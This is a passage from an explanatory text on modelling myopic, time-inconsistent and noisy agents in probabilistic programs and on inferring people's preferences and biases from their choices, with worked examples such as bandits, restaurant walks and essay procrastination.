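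Commitment is another difference. A Reward-myopic agent doesn't foresee a conflict with its later self, so it has no reason to give anything up to restrict that self. *Myopia and Discounting*, an economics paper, reaches a similar result with a different mechanism, in which people's picture of the future is imperfect and takes effort to form. Its agents systematically reverse their preferences but don't want commitment, because imperfect foresight isn't a self-control problem. Fred's nicotine patches are therefore hard to explain by short-sightedness alone.

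### Expecting to stop learning

The Update-myopic agent counts all future rewards, but plans as if it would stop learning from observations after C<sub>m</sub> steps. In reality it goes on learning. Like the Naive discounter, it has a wrong picture of its future self, and the program again uses the delay to represent the mistake:

```
      var moved = advance(belief, action)
      var nextBelief = delay < bound ? update(moved, seen) : moved
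```

Past the bound, the imagined self still tracks its own movements but ignores what it sees. With C<sub>m</sub> = 1, the usual choice, the agent imagines one informative action and then assumes it will stick with whatever looks best. For the four slot machines, each of which either pays or doesn't, the agent considers eight outcomes before each choice. In the book's timing test, which runs from two to eight trials, the Update-myopic agent's runtime grows more slowly than the optimal agent's.

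The approximation does little harm in problems like the slot machines, known as bandits (after "one-armed bandit"). Each option, or arm, has an unknown payoff, and the agent can investigate any arm at any time, so one step of imagined learning is enough to show the value of any observation it could make next.

In other POMDPs the useful information may be further away. The book illustrates this with someone looking for a restaurant in a foreign city. Restaurant A has a known quality of 3. Restaurants D and E are further off, and the agent knows that one is a 5 and the other a 0, but not which. An optimal agent walks up to them, sees from how busy they are which is the 5, and eats there. An Update-myopic agent with a low bound expects to have stopped learning by the time it gets there. It imagines choosing between D and E blindly, which is worth 2.5 on average, so it goes to A or investigates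 somewhere closer. If it did reach D or E, it could easily tell which was better.

### Chocolate or champagne

The two agents behave differently in another of the book's examples. One arm always gives chocolate, which is worth c to the agent. The other either always gives champagne, worth 20, or never does, and the agent thinks the chance of "always" is 0.3. The agent can find out which is true by trying that arm once. Trying an uncertain arm to learn what it gives is called exploration.

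With T trials left, always taking chocolate is worth Tc. If the agent tries the other arm, it gets champagne on all T trials with probability 0.3, and otherwise loses one trial and returns to chocolate for the remaining T − 1. An optimal agent therefore explores when

0.3 × 20T + 0.7 × (T − 1)c > Tc

which simplifies to c < 6T / (0.3T + 0.7).

A Reward-myopic agent with C<sub>g</sub> = 1 compares only the immediate values. The uncertain arm is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 on the first try, so the agent explores only when c is below 6, however many trials there are. An Update-myopic agent with C<sub>m</sub> = 1 matches the optimal agent here, because there is nothing more to learn after one observation.

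| Trials left | Optimal agent explores if c is below | Reward-myopic agent (C<sub>g</sub> = 1) | Update-myopic agent (C<sub>m</sub> = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 6 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 6 | 16.2 |

With a longer bound, the Reward-myopic agent uses the optimal agent's formula with C<sub>g</sub> in place of T, as long as at least C<sub>g</sub> trials remain. If C<sub>g</sub> = 3, it explores below 11.25. If it doesn't explore on the first trial, it never will, because its planning horizon stays the same or shrinks on later trials.

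For c = 10 and ten trials, the Reward-myopic agent with C<sub>g</sub> = 1 takes chocolate every time and earns 100. Exploring first would earn 123 on average.

Noise can partly make up for this. With α = 1, the same agent tries the uncertain arm by mistake on about 2 per cent of trials, so it has a 17 per cent chance of finding out about the champagne within ten trials. With α = 0.1, it tries the arm on about 40 per cent of trials and finds out almost at once, but it keeps making mistakes afterwards. In the book's simulation of a different two-armed bandit, an agent with C<sub>g</sub> = 1 and α = 10 earns nearly the average reward of an agent that knows the better arm from the start. Without noise, it would only try arms that look best in the short term.

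Even a time-consistent agent's choices depend on its patience. The book describes someone who picks a skiing destination every year for ten years. They know Tahoe is worth 1. Chile is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while Switzerland is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5. Without discounting, both unknown resorts are worth trying if the first disappoints. If each year's delay halves the value of a holiday, Switzerland is still worth trying but Chile isn't. So when someone sticks to a familiar option, the cause might be a short horizon, impatience, low expectations of the alternatives, or a strong preference for that option.

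### How people play bandits

Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, compared several models with the choices of 451 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each person played 20 games, each with four arms and 15 trials. Every arm paid out with a fixed probability, which the player had to discover.

One model was a rule called Knowledge Gradient, which is an Update-myopic planner with C<sub>m</sub> = 1. It scores an arm by its expected immediate reward, plus the number of later trials multiplied by how much one try is expected to improve the best known option. In the chocolate problem with c = 10 and ten trials, the uncertain arm scores 6 + 9 × 3 = 33 and chocolate scores 10. Zhang and Yu compared Knowledge Gradient with optimal planning and two simpler rules. One keeps choosing an arm until it gives no reward, then switches. The other usually picks the arm with the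 best record and occasionally picks at random.

Each model was judged by the probability it gave to each choice in games held out from fitting. The best model combined Knowledge Gradient with a "forgetful" learner, which assumes that an arm's payout rate may have changed since the last trial, although the rates stayed fixed during each game.

Their list of rules didn't include softmax choice on immediate expected reward. In *Human learning and decision-making in the bandit task* (Guo and Yu, 2019), 107 students played 50 four-armed games of 15 trials each. Softmax predicted their choices significantly better than Knowledge Gradient, even after Guo and Yu added noise to Knowledge Gradient to make the comparison fair. They also cite a 2015 study with the same result. In the terms used here, softmax on immediate reward is a noisy Reward-myopic agent with C<sub>g</sub> = 1. The forgetful learner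 again fit best.

The evidence favours short-sighted planning over optimal planning, but it's less clear what kind of short-sightedness people have. Which rule wins depends on which rules are compared, as the change of winner between 2013 and 2019 shows. Both experiments also used short games in which a player can investigate any arm immediately, so they provide little evidence about people who need a plan of several steps to reach the information, as in the restaurant search.

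Guo and Yu also found that the players were pessimistic. They asked 32 of the students to estimate the payout rates of arms they had never tried. The estimates were significantly below the true average in three of the four environments, even though the students had seen samples from each. In simulations, this pessimism partly compensated for the simple choice rule and the mistaken belief that payouts change, and the students earned only slightly less than an optimal player. A modeller who gives simulated players a short horizon but accurate expectations could therefore get their behaviour wrong, so the prior belief needs to be fitted along with the planner.

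### Biases the programs leave out

These planners don't forget anything, and the wording of a choice doesn't affect their decisions. The online book lists forgetting and sensitivity to wording as failings, along with loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) and errors in computing expected utility, but doesn't build any of these into its agents.

Adding loss aversion would take a small change to `utility`. The programmer could measure each outcome as a change from a reference point and multiply any loss by a constant, say 2. An agent offered an even chance of winning 15 or losing 10 would then value the bet at 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 and refuse it, although the bet gains 2.5 on average. In a sequence of bets, the programmer must decide when the reference point moves. After losing 10, the agent might measure later outcomes from its new total or from its old one, and these lead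 to different behaviour.

Framing effects are changes in choice caused by describing the same options differently. If someone has been given 50, "keep 20" and "lose 30" describe the same result. The planners here take only the result as input, so they can't respond to the change in wording. A programmer could add the description to the input and use it to set the reference point. If losses count double, "keep 20" would then score +20 and "lose 30" would score −60.

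For forgetting, the learner in Zhang and Yu's study suggests a method. Before each update, it mixes the current belief with the original prior, keeping a share γ of the current belief. Their learner does this because it expects the world to change, but the same calculation can represent a fading memory:

```
var fade = function(belief) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    return flip(gamma) ? sample(belief) : sample(original)
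  }})
}
```

`flip(gamma)` returns true with probability γ. Only the hidden part of the state should fade this way, since Carla doesn't forget where she is standing.

Suppose the noodle shop has closed permanently, and each night Carla keeps 95 per cent of her belief about it. When she reads the sign, she gives the shop no chance of being open. The next day she puts that chance at 4.5 per cent, and four days after reading the sign she puts it at 17 per cent. This is above the one-in-seven threshold, so she walks to the closed shop again. The programmer also has to decide whether she expects to forget, which is the same choice as between a Naive and a Sophisticated discounter. If she does, and writing a note is less trouble than the wasted walk, she will write one.

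## Setting up the inference

So far the planners have used an agent's preferences and biases to predict behaviour. To use them to infer preferences and biases from behaviour, an observer lists the kinds of agent she is willing to consider, gives each a prior probability and applies Bayes' rule. The observer's choice of agents and priors can determine what she infers.

### Six parameters and a product

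The online book by Evans and his co-authors describes an agent by six parameters:

θ = ⟨U, α, b<sub>0</sub>, k, ν, C⟩

U, α and k are the utilities, noise and discount constant introduced earlier. The agent starts with belief b<sub>0</sub>, ν indicates whether it is Naive or Sophisticated, and C is its myopia bound, which is infinite for an agent that looks all the way ahead. To keep the formula short, the book uses a single C, so the observer considers Reward-myopic or Update-myopic agents but not both at once.

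Suppose the observer has a record of the state s<sub>i</sub>, what the agent saw and the action a<sub>i</sub> at every step i. To find how probable the record is for a given θ, she multiplies three kinds of probability: that the agent sees what it saw in that state, that it chooses the action it chose, and that the world then moves to the next state. The first and third depend on the world and are the same for every θ, so they cancel when she rescales. This leaves the prior and the agent's choices:

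P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) × ∏<sub>i</sub> P(a<sub>i</sub> | s<sub>i</sub>, b<sub>i</sub>, U, α, k, ν, C)

Each factor in the product is the softmax probability that `choose` already computes. The observer computes the agent's belief b<sub>i</sub> by updating b<sub>0</sub> with Bayes' rule on everything the agent has seen up to step i, so she needs to know what the agent saw. If Carla walks towards the noodle shop before she reads the sign, she probably likes noodles, but if she does so afterwards, there is some other explanation. An observer who doesn't know whether Carla saw the sign has to average over both possibilities.

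The delay d doesn't appear in the formula because only imagined actions have a delay above 0. If someone procrastinates for nine days, the observer therefore calls `choose` nine times, each with a delay of 0.

For the essay problem, the whole inference looks like this:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var reward = uniformDraw([0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8])
  var k = uniformDraw([0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4])
  var alpha = categorical({
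    vs: [0.1, 1, 10, 100, 1000],
    ps: [0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3]
  })
  var choose = makeStudent(reward, k, alpha)
  map(function(day) {
    observe(choose(day.state, 0), day.action)
  }, days)
  return { reward, k, alpha }
}})
```

`makeStudent` builds the Naive planner with the sampled parameters, and `days` holds the nine observed states and actions. The parameter values and their probabilities come from the book. The observer already knows that doing the work lowers utility by 1 and that each day of waiting lowers the reward by 0.1.

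### What the grid does to the answer

Evans and colleagues give each parameter an independent uniform prior on a bounded interval, then replace the interval with a grid of points. Even with uniform priors, the inference depends on where the grid stops, and the essay problem is small enough to show how much.

Take only the students with α = 1,000, who make almost no random errors. There are 8 × 5 = 40 of them. On the last day, such a student writes the essay if her reward is above 1.8 + k. On earlier days, if k is above 0, she puts it off when the reward is below 1 + 2k − 0.1(1 + k)/k. Without discounting, she never puts off an essay she means to write. So the 40 students behave in only three ways:

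| k | Never writes if the reward is | Writes on the last day if it is | Writes at once if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | 2 to 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 2 to 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 or 2 | – | 3 to 8 |
| 2 | 0.5, 2 or 3 | 4 | 5 to 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 5 | 6, 7 or 8 | – |

If the observer sees eight days of waiting and then work, four students remain, each with a posterior probability of a quarter. The expected reward is 6.25, and the probability that k = 4 is three-quarters.

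If the observer had stopped her grid for k at 2, or her grid for the reward at 5, she would have been certain that the reward was 4. If she had added k = 3, students with rewards of 5 and 6 would have fit the data along with the other four. The reward and k trade off because a steeper discounter needs a bigger reward to write the essay at all. When the data don't resolve such a trade-off, the inference depends on where the grid ends.

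The row for k = 0 contains the time-consistent students. Without it, an observer who saw a student write on the first day would have to conclude that she discounts at least a little. When the row is included, 24 students in the grid fit that observation and 7 of them don't discount, so the probability of no bias rises from 0.20 to 0.29. The rise is small because mild discounters also write on the first day. If the grid had only the k = 0 row, noise would be the only explanation for a student who waits eight days and then writes.

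The prior on noise matters most when the data are few. A student with α = 0.1 comes close to tossing a coin each day, so whatever her reward and k, the probability that she waits eight times and then writes is about 1 in 500. For α = 1,000, it is 1 in 10, because 4 of the 40 students do this. Suppose the observer considers only these two noise levels. If the observer gives α = 0.1 a prior probability of 50 per cent, the observer ends up 98 per cent sure that the student is a deliberate procrastinator. With a prior probability of 90 per cent for α = 0.1, this falls to 85 per cent, and with 99 per cent, to 34 per cent.

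The observer's estimate of the reward changes too. A coin-tosser's choices reveal almost nothing about their preferences, so the more weight the observer puts on noise, the closer her estimate stays to the prior average of 4.4. It is 6.2 with the first prior and 5.1 with the last. Evans and colleagues found a similar effect in an example where someone eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, which rises as they lower the prior probability of high noise.

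The observer also has to decide how much of the record to use. The formula scores each action separately, so she could condition on the last day alone. Then 27 of the 40 students would fit, because any student with a big enough reward would write on the last day if she got that far. The observer would learn that the essay is worth something to the student, but learn almost nothing about procrastination.

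She could also write a program that simulates whole trajectories and keeps the ones that match the record. If she knows every state, this gives the same posterior as scoring the actions one by one, but it takes more computation. With four possible moves per step, a nine-step walk has 262,144 sequences of moves. She needs to consider whole trajectories when the record has gaps. If she knows only that Alice left home and ended up at D2, she has to add up the probabilities of all the routes that lead there, and she loses the evidence that Alice set out towards the café.

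### Running every agent

Enumeration runs the planner for every combination on the grid, multiplies each combination's prior by the probabilities of the observed actions, and rescales the results at the end. The result is exact for that grid. Evans and colleagues computed their posteriors by combining enumeration with dynamic programming, the kind of caching that `dp.cache` does. Stuhlmüller and Goodman had earlier developed a method of this kind in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012).

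Dynamic programming makes a large difference even in the essay problem. To score all nine days for one Naive student, the program must compute 45 different choices, 9 real and 36 imagined. Without `dp.cache` it would call `choose` 511 times, because `value` works out the next day's options twice, once to predict the choice and once to value it. This doubles the work with each extra day of planning. With thirty chances to write the essay, the counts are 465 with caching and just over a billion without.

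Caching doesn't help with the number of agents, which each new parameter multiplies:

| Parameters on the grid | Agents |
|---|---|
| Reward (8 values), noise (5), discount (5) | 200 |
| Also Naive or Sophisticated (2) | 400 |
| Also a myopia bound (6) | 2,400 |
| Also the cost of the work (5) | 12,000 |
| Also the penalty for waiting (5) | 60,000 |

The number of possible agents is even larger for the restaurant map. Donuts, the café and noodles each have an immediate and a delayed utility, and five values for each of these six numbers give 15,625 utility functions. With five noise levels, five discount rates and the two types, there are 781,250 agents. If the observer is also unsure how strongly the agent believes that D1 and the noodle shop are open, five values for each belief raise the total to 19.5 million.

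Uncertainty also makes each agent slower to run, because its planner has to consider belief states. With 200 agents on the grid, the 1,001 records of wins and losses for two slot machines become about 200,000. For four machines and fifteen trials, the total is 98 million, before counting delays. Programmers use approximations such as sequential Monte Carlo for planners of that size.

### An inference inside an inference

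Each time the observer's `Infer` scores an action, it calls the student's `Infer`. Merging the two would change the posterior, though it may seem simpler. In the lunch example, suppose the programmer dropped the inner `Infer` and had the observer's program call `factor` directly with the utility of whatever the woman ate. After one donut, the weights for the two hypotheses would be e and 1/e, and the posterior for the donut hypothesis would be 0.88 instead of 0.73. After one salad, which has a utility of 0 under both hypotheses, the posterior would stay at 0.5, even though choosing a salad is evidence about her tastes.

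The merged program favours hypotheses on which she enjoyed her lunch. The correct program compares the donut with the salad she could have had by dividing the donut's weight by the total weight of both. That total is e + 1 under the donut hypothesis and 1/e + 1 under the salad hypothesis. The inner `Infer` does this division separately for each hypothesis.

Adding up the options is easy with two foods, but with many actions and long plans a programmer might have the inner `Infer` estimate the probabilities from random samples instead. Suppose it draws two foods at random, weights each by the exponential of its utility and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Under the donut hypothesis, it draws two donuts a quarter of the time and estimates the probability of a donut as 1. A quarter of the time it draws two salads and estimates 0. Otherwise it draws one of each and gets the right answer, 0.73.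 The average estimate is therefore 0.62 instead of 0.73. Under the salad hypothesis, it is 0.38 instead of 0.27.

Averaging over a million outer samples, each with its own inner estimate, will therefore give 0.62, and using ten million won't improve the result.

| Inner samples per call | Posterior for the donut hypothesis after one donut |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.616 |
| 10 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.729 |
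| Exact | 0.731 |

The division causes this, because each estimate of the total weight may be right on average, but its reciprocal isn't.

Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, proved how the error behaves in general. With N<sub>0</sub> outer samples and N<sub>1</sub> inner samples per call, the expected squared error is

σ² / N<sub>0</sub> + δ² / N<sub>1</sub>²

plus smaller terms, where σ and δ are constants that depend on the problem. The first term is random scatter and the second is the square of the bias. If N<sub>1</sub> stays fixed, the second term never shrinks. The theorem covers programs that draw samples from the inner inference. Rainforth adds that conditioning on the inner result, as the observer does here, is still a nested inference, and that it can raise further difficulties in working out the probability of a given output.

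He also tested Anglican, a language similar to WebPPL, on a small nested model. By default it behaved as if N<sub>1</sub> were fixed at 2, and its results were similar to those of a program that ignored the inner evidence. The remedy, given in an earlier paper, *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017), is to increase the computation for each inner call as the program makes that call more often. The textbook *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) repeats the warning for probabilistic languages in general.

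Even a correct scheme needs many samples. The best way to divide them is to make N<sub>1</sub> grow with the square root of N<sub>0</sub>. The squared error then falls in proportion to T<sup>−2/(D+2)</sup>, where T is the total number of samples and D is the number of nested layers. Cutting the squared error by a factor of 100 therefore takes 100 times as many samples without nesting, 1,000 times as many with one nested layer, and 10,000 times as many with two.

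A planner is nested because each day it simulates contains another choice. Softmax exponentiates an expected utility, and if that utility is an estimate, the exponential is biased too. By the same formula, a plan with nine layers would need a hundred billion times as many samples for the same improvement.

One of the exceptions Rainforth describes fits the agents here. If the inner inference can receive only finitely many inputs, the program can solve each case once and store the result, and the error shrinks at the ordinary rate. The essay grid has 200 students and nine days, so the observer makes only 1,800 distinct calls at delay 0, and enumeration solves each one exactly. Another exception is an inner method that produces exact samples. Church, an older language, does this by running the inner program repeatedly until its condition holds. This works only for conditions with positive probability,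 and it gets slower with each layer of nesting.

The problem returns if the observer draws utilities from a continuous range, because she almost never draws the same value twice, so the cache stops helping. She can still sample the utilities safely if she runs the planner exactly for each one. If the planner is too big to run exactly, Rainforth proposes giving each new inner call more samples than the last and keeping the earlier results unchanged. With his recommended settings, the bias is at most twice that of a scheme that refines every earlier call.

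### Software in 2026

The book's examples still run in a browser, but WebPPL is no longer being developed. Its latest release dates from April 2019, according to GitPedia's *Webppl*. The notes accompanying the book's source code, reproduced in GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, describe the language as no longer actively maintained, and the site uses a 2019 build that its maintainers deliberately froze. In *My WebPPL page*, Kjellerstrand switches to an old version of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, to run WebPPL on his own machine. WebPPL remains a good way to learn the method, but anyone starting a large project would have to deal with these problems.

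The closest successor is memo, which Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, designed for models of people thinking about people. It also enumerates, but it turns the model into operations on large arrays that a graphics processor can carry out in parallel. A softmax choice takes one line, in the form given by COSMOS Summer School's *memo tutorial sidebar*:

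```
student: chooses(a in Actions, wpp=exp(alpha * eu(a)))
```

Here `wpp` stands for "with probability proportional to", and `eu` would be the programmer's function for expected utility. The developers' package page for *memo* lists speedups of 3,000 times or more and a POMDP solver in 15 lines. The conference tutorial *Building computational models of social cognition in memo*, by Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner, gives a lower range of 100 to 1,000 times. Both are the developers' own figures, and a user can't tell from them how a particular planner will perform.

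For biased agents, memo's handling of beliefs may matter as much as its speed. Its `thinks` statement holds one agent's model of another. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) explains that if Zoe has a false belief about where Ali is, her choice depends on that belief and not on Ali's true location. The compiler also reports an error if one agent uses something only another could know, a mistake that MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* compares to mind-reading. Letting Carla plan with the shop's real state would be a mistake of this kind. The check concerns who knows what, so it wouldn't catch a wrong delay.

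Because memo works by enumeration, it can handle only finite lists of possibilities, although a programmer can divide a continuous range into a fine grid. Memo's own guide recommends another language, Gen, for designing sampling methods such as particle filters, and either Gen or WebPPL for open-ended hypotheses such as programs generated by a grammar. Memo was built for problems like joint inference over utilities and biases on a grid.

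### Checks before using real data

An inference program returns a posterior even if its planner has a bug or the data are insufficient to answer the question. Three checks catch many of these problems.

1. Recover known parameters. Choose an agent, simulate its behaviour, give the behaviour to the observer and see whether the posterior settles on the agent you chose. The essay problem fails this check. If you simulate a student with a reward of 4 and k = 2, the observer who considers the 40 nearly noise-free students gives the right one a probability of only a quarter and expects a reward of 6.25. The program has no bug, but one essay can't separate the four students. The remedy is a second task with known stakes, such as a choice between a utility of 10 today and 35 tomorrow. With k = 2 the 35 is worth 11.7 today, so she waits, and with k = 4 it is worth 7, so she doesn't. Once the observer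 sees her wait, only the right student is left. It's worth repeating the check with agents that lie between the grid points, since real people will.

2. Vary the priors. Extend each range, add points in the middle, and change the weight on high noise. If the estimated reward moves from 4 to 6.25 when k = 4 joins the grid, the data haven't determined it, and anyone who uses the estimate should see both numbers.

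3. Inspect posterior predictions. Draw agents from the posterior, simulate what they do, and compare this with the real record, preferably with days that the observer didn't use. Suppose the grid contains only students who don't discount. The observer will still rank them and pick a winner, but even the winner would wait eight days and then write only about once in 500 attempts.

A program can pass the first check and still infer people's preferences incorrectly, because the simulated student follows the observer's model exactly and a real student may not.

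## What the method recovers on small tasks

Evans and his co-authors, in a paper and an online book, report inferences from very short records: one walk to a restaurant, three walks, nine days of not writing an essay, and one choice between two slot machines. They usually analyze the same record with a second model that leaves out the bias, so any difference between the two answers comes from including the bias.

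### One walk to a restaurant

Alice sets out on the direct route to the café, turns off at D2 and eats a donut. If the observer knows that Alice has accurate beliefs and that the two donut branches are identical, the posterior leaves two explanations. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is a Naive discounter. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than a donut, since she headed for it, but not much more, since she stopped at D2.

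In the earlier example, a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, the café has only a delayed utility, and walking has no penalty. With k = 2, a noise-free Alice takes this route if the café's delayed utility is between 3.4 and 12. Below 3.4 she would have gone straight to D1. The walk constrains only the ratio of the café's utility to the donut's, because doubling every utility would leave a noise-free agent's choices unchanged.

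The other explanation requires more noise when steps cost more. If each step costs 0.1, a donut lover loses only 0.1 by going to D2 instead of D1. With α = 10 she would make that mistake roughly one time in four, though she would almost never pick a restaurant worth 1 less to her. So no single value of α counts as "very noisy", and an observer who assumes a low step cost will more easily dismiss Alice's route as a mistake.

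Beth takes the loop and reaches the café. Her walk tells the observer about her discount rate as well as her tastes, and the two are tied together. If she cared little for the café, she would have gone to the nearer donut branch at any discount rate. If she cared a great deal for it and discounted only mildly, she could have taken the direct route past D2 without giving in. Evans and colleagues find that the posterior is highest where the café's utility and k are in balance. With the donut fixed as before, these are the values that produce each walk:

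| k | Café's delayed utility, if the walk is Alice's | Café's delayed utility, if the walk is Beth's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 5.0 | 3.3 to 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 to 8.3 | 4.5 to 8.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 to 12.0 | 5.4 to 12.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 to 15.1 | 6.0 to 15.1 |

The upper limit is the same for both women because either would resist the donut at D2's door at that value. An observer who knew that the café was worth 10 to Beth could conclude that her k was above about 1.4. Without that knowledge, one walk leaves a wide range of possible pairs of k and café value, from mild discounters who like the café a little to steep discounters who love it.

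### When the walker may be wrong about the shops

If the noodle shop is closed and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew that, a false belief is a third possible explanation for her route, along with temptation and noise. Carla took the same route because she thought the shop was open.

This explanation also links two unknowns, Carla's liking for noodles and her belief that the shop was open. She valued noodles at 3 and would have tried the shop if she thought it had more than a one in seven chance of being open. If she valued them at 6, a 5 per cent chance would be enough, and at 2.2 she would need 33 per cent.

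In the posterior that Evans and colleagues plot, if Beth strongly believed the shop was open, she probably also valued noodles highly. If she believed it was closed, her walk is no evidence about whether she likes noodles, since she would have ignored the shop either way. An observer therefore needs to know whether she thought the shop was open to infer her preference from the walk.

False beliefs can also explain Alice's walk, since she may not have known that D1 was open. If the observer no longer assumes that the branches are identical, she may have preferred D2's donuts. Evans and colleagues compared these explanations by computing how probable the walk is under each one, averaged over everything else the observer doesn't know. False beliefs and plain preferences both scored higher than time inconsistency, for Alice and for Beth.

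The table above shows why. Even if the observer is sure that Beth is Sophisticated, she would go somewhere else under most combinations of utility and discount rate, and at k = 0.5 the café's utility has to fall in an interval only 1.7 wide. A false belief about the noodle shop leads to the same walk over a much larger range of tastes. Averaging over the unknowns penalises an explanation that works only for finely tuned values. So although Evans and colleagues built the planner to represent temptation, the inference favours that explanation only when evidence rules out the simpler ones. Knowing that the walker had accurate beliefs would be evidence of this kind.

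### Two donuts and one trip to the café

The next record has three episodes with the same agent. She eats donuts in two of them and takes Beth's loop to the café in the other. An observer who counts choices will conclude that she prefers donuts. In the lunch example, two donuts and a salad gave the donut hypothesis a probability of 0.73.

Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.05. The comparison model, which has no time inconsistency, infers that she prefers donuts. It can explain her trip to the café only as noise, so its predictions of her future choices are spread widely.

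The two donuts count for less in the first model because a discounter who prefers the café may still take a donut when one is close by and the café isn't. The loop can outweigh them because someone who preferred donuts would have no reason to walk past two branches the long way round, unless she was choosing almost at random.

The loop also makes the result depend on the prior for noise, because an observer who expects near-random choice can dismiss the loop as an accident.

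The model favours the café only slightly, with a probability of 0.59. Someone who acted on that result would be wrong about four times in ten, even if every assumption in the model were true. Exact enumeration has no sampling error, so it's unclear what the plus or minus 0.05 measures, and Evans and colleagues don't explain it. The example shows that allowing for temptation can change which food the model favours, but it doesn't show that three meals are enough to learn someone's tastes.

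### Waiting for the last day

In the online book, the observer watches a student who has nine chances to write an essay and writes it only at the last one. After each day the observer updates estimates of the reward, the noise and the discount rate, and predicts whether the student will write the essay at the last chance if it is still unwritten by then.

These estimates come from two models. The Optimal model assumes that the student doesn't discount, and allows only for softmax noise. The Possibly Discounting model uses the whole grid of students described earlier, so it includes Naive discounters as well as every student in the Optimal model. Including both matters for real procrastinators, because *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* (Chebolu and Dayan, 2024) argues that either kind of decision can account for their delay.

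Under the Optimal model, waiting is strong evidence that the reward is small. Each wait lowers a non-discounting student's utility by 0.1, so if she wants to write the essay and her α is 1,000, the odds against her waiting one day are e<sup>100</sup> to 1. The first wait therefore all but rules out nearly noise-free students for whom the essay is worthwhile. The only reward in the prior too small to justify the work is 0.5, and its probability rises from 12.5 per cent before any waits to about 40 per cent after one and 99 per cent after eight.

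Before the student's last chance to write the essay, the Optimal model gives a probability of 0.005 that they will write it, while the Possibly Discounting model gives about 0.2. The book's question to readers is whether they would confidently rule out a last-minute effort from someone who hasn't started with two days left, and most people who have been students would not.

The second model's probability goes no higher than 0.2 because most of the students who wait eight times would not then write. Of the 40 students with α = 1,000, 16 would wait eight times and only 4 of those would then write, which gives a probability of 0.25. The other 12 either don't want the reward enough or discount so steeply that the work feels too unpleasant even on the last day. The noisier students bring the probability down a little. A student with α = 10 who keeps planning to write tomorrow will usually write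 by accident before the last day, so most of those who get that far don't intend to write at all.

Then she writes it. The first row below is the book's result, and the others come from recalculating the posteriors with its priors.

| | Optimal model | Possibly Discounting model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, after eight waits, that she writes at the last chance | 0.005 | about 0.2 |
| Expected reward just before she writes | 0.5 | about 3 |
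| Expected reward just after | 4.7 | about 6 |
| Probability that α is at least 100, just before | 0.7 | about 0.8 |
| Probability that α is at least 100, just after | almost 0 | about 0.9 |

Until now, the Optimal model had inferred that the student chose steadily and didn't care about the essay. It now has to infer that she did care, and that her choices were so erratic that she missed a good option eight times in a row. The Possibly Discounting model also raises its estimate of the reward, but its estimate of the noise in her choices barely changes, because it already gave some weight to students who plan to work and keep putting it off.

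The Optimal model's new estimate of 4.7 has moved back towards the prior average of 4.4 because the model now treats the student's choices as noise. It does not mean the model has inferred that she values the essay.

The models also predict different behavior if the student gets a second essay on the same terms. The Optimal model gives a probability of about 0.53 that she writes it on the first day, and about 1 in 600 that she again waits eight times and then works. The Possibly Discounting model gives that repetition a probability of about 0.9. The reward estimates are hard to check against a real student, but one more essay would be an easy test of these predictions and would nearly settle which model is better.

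### Broken promises and risky mountains

The slides by Evans and colleagues contain an earlier procrastination problem in which the work never gets done. You can promise a friend that you will comment on her paper, which she will submit in eight days. Writing the comments lowers your utility by 1, but once they are written you receive a utility of R every day until the deadline. Each day the promise is outstanding lowers your utility by a tiny amount. The observer sees you make the promise immediately and then do nothing for seven days.

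An optimal agent without noise would not behave like this. If R is above about a sixth, the work is worthwhile, so the agent promises to do it and then does it promptly. Otherwise it never makes the promise. The promise suggests that R is high and the inaction suggests that it is low, so under a model that assumes optimal planning, the behavior implies that you are very noisy. A Naive discounter makes the promise because he expects to do the work the next day, and every day after that he again expects to do it the next day.

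Both models infer that R is low on average. The model that allows for discounting gives a higher value, because a steep discount rate could also explain why the work wasn't done. In the essay problem, the final burst of work shows that the reward mattered. Without such evidence here, even an observer who allows for procrastination should suspect that you didn't care very much about helping.

The slides apply the same reasoning to a different weakness, the neglect of small risks. John can climb a short peak or a taller, more spectacular one that carries a small probability of disaster. He knows the probability and chooses the taller peak. The observer wants to infer how much he values it. One model assumes that John computes expected utility exactly. The Monte Carlo model assumes that he imagines a limited number of climbs and averages the results, so he may never imagine a disaster.

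Suppose a disaster has a utility of −1,000 and climbing the short peak has a utility of 100. An exact planner will risk the taller peak only if its utility is above 111 when the risk of disaster is 1 per cent, or above 222 when the risk is 10 per cent. A hiker who plans by imagining ten climbs will imagine no disasters 90 per cent of the time at the lower risk and 35 per cent of the time at the higher risk. He will then choose the taller peak if its utility is above 100. If John plans this way, an observer who assumes exact planning will mistake his failure to imagine an accident for a strong preference for tall mountains.

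### Chocolate, again

The book's other inference problem returns to the agent who can take chocolate or try for champagne. The observer knows what champagne is worth to the agent and how likely he thinks he is to get it, but not what chocolate is worth to him. She assumes almost no noise. Her prior for the value of chocolate is uniform over the whole numbers from 0 to 19, plus 25, with an average of 10.2. She sees him take the chocolate.

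A discovery is worth more when the agent has more trials left to enjoy it. An optimal agent who passes up the champagne must therefore value chocolate at more than 9.2 with two trials left, and at more than 16.2 with ten. Under the Optimal model, the inferred value of chocolate rises with the number of trials left, although the observed choice is always the same.

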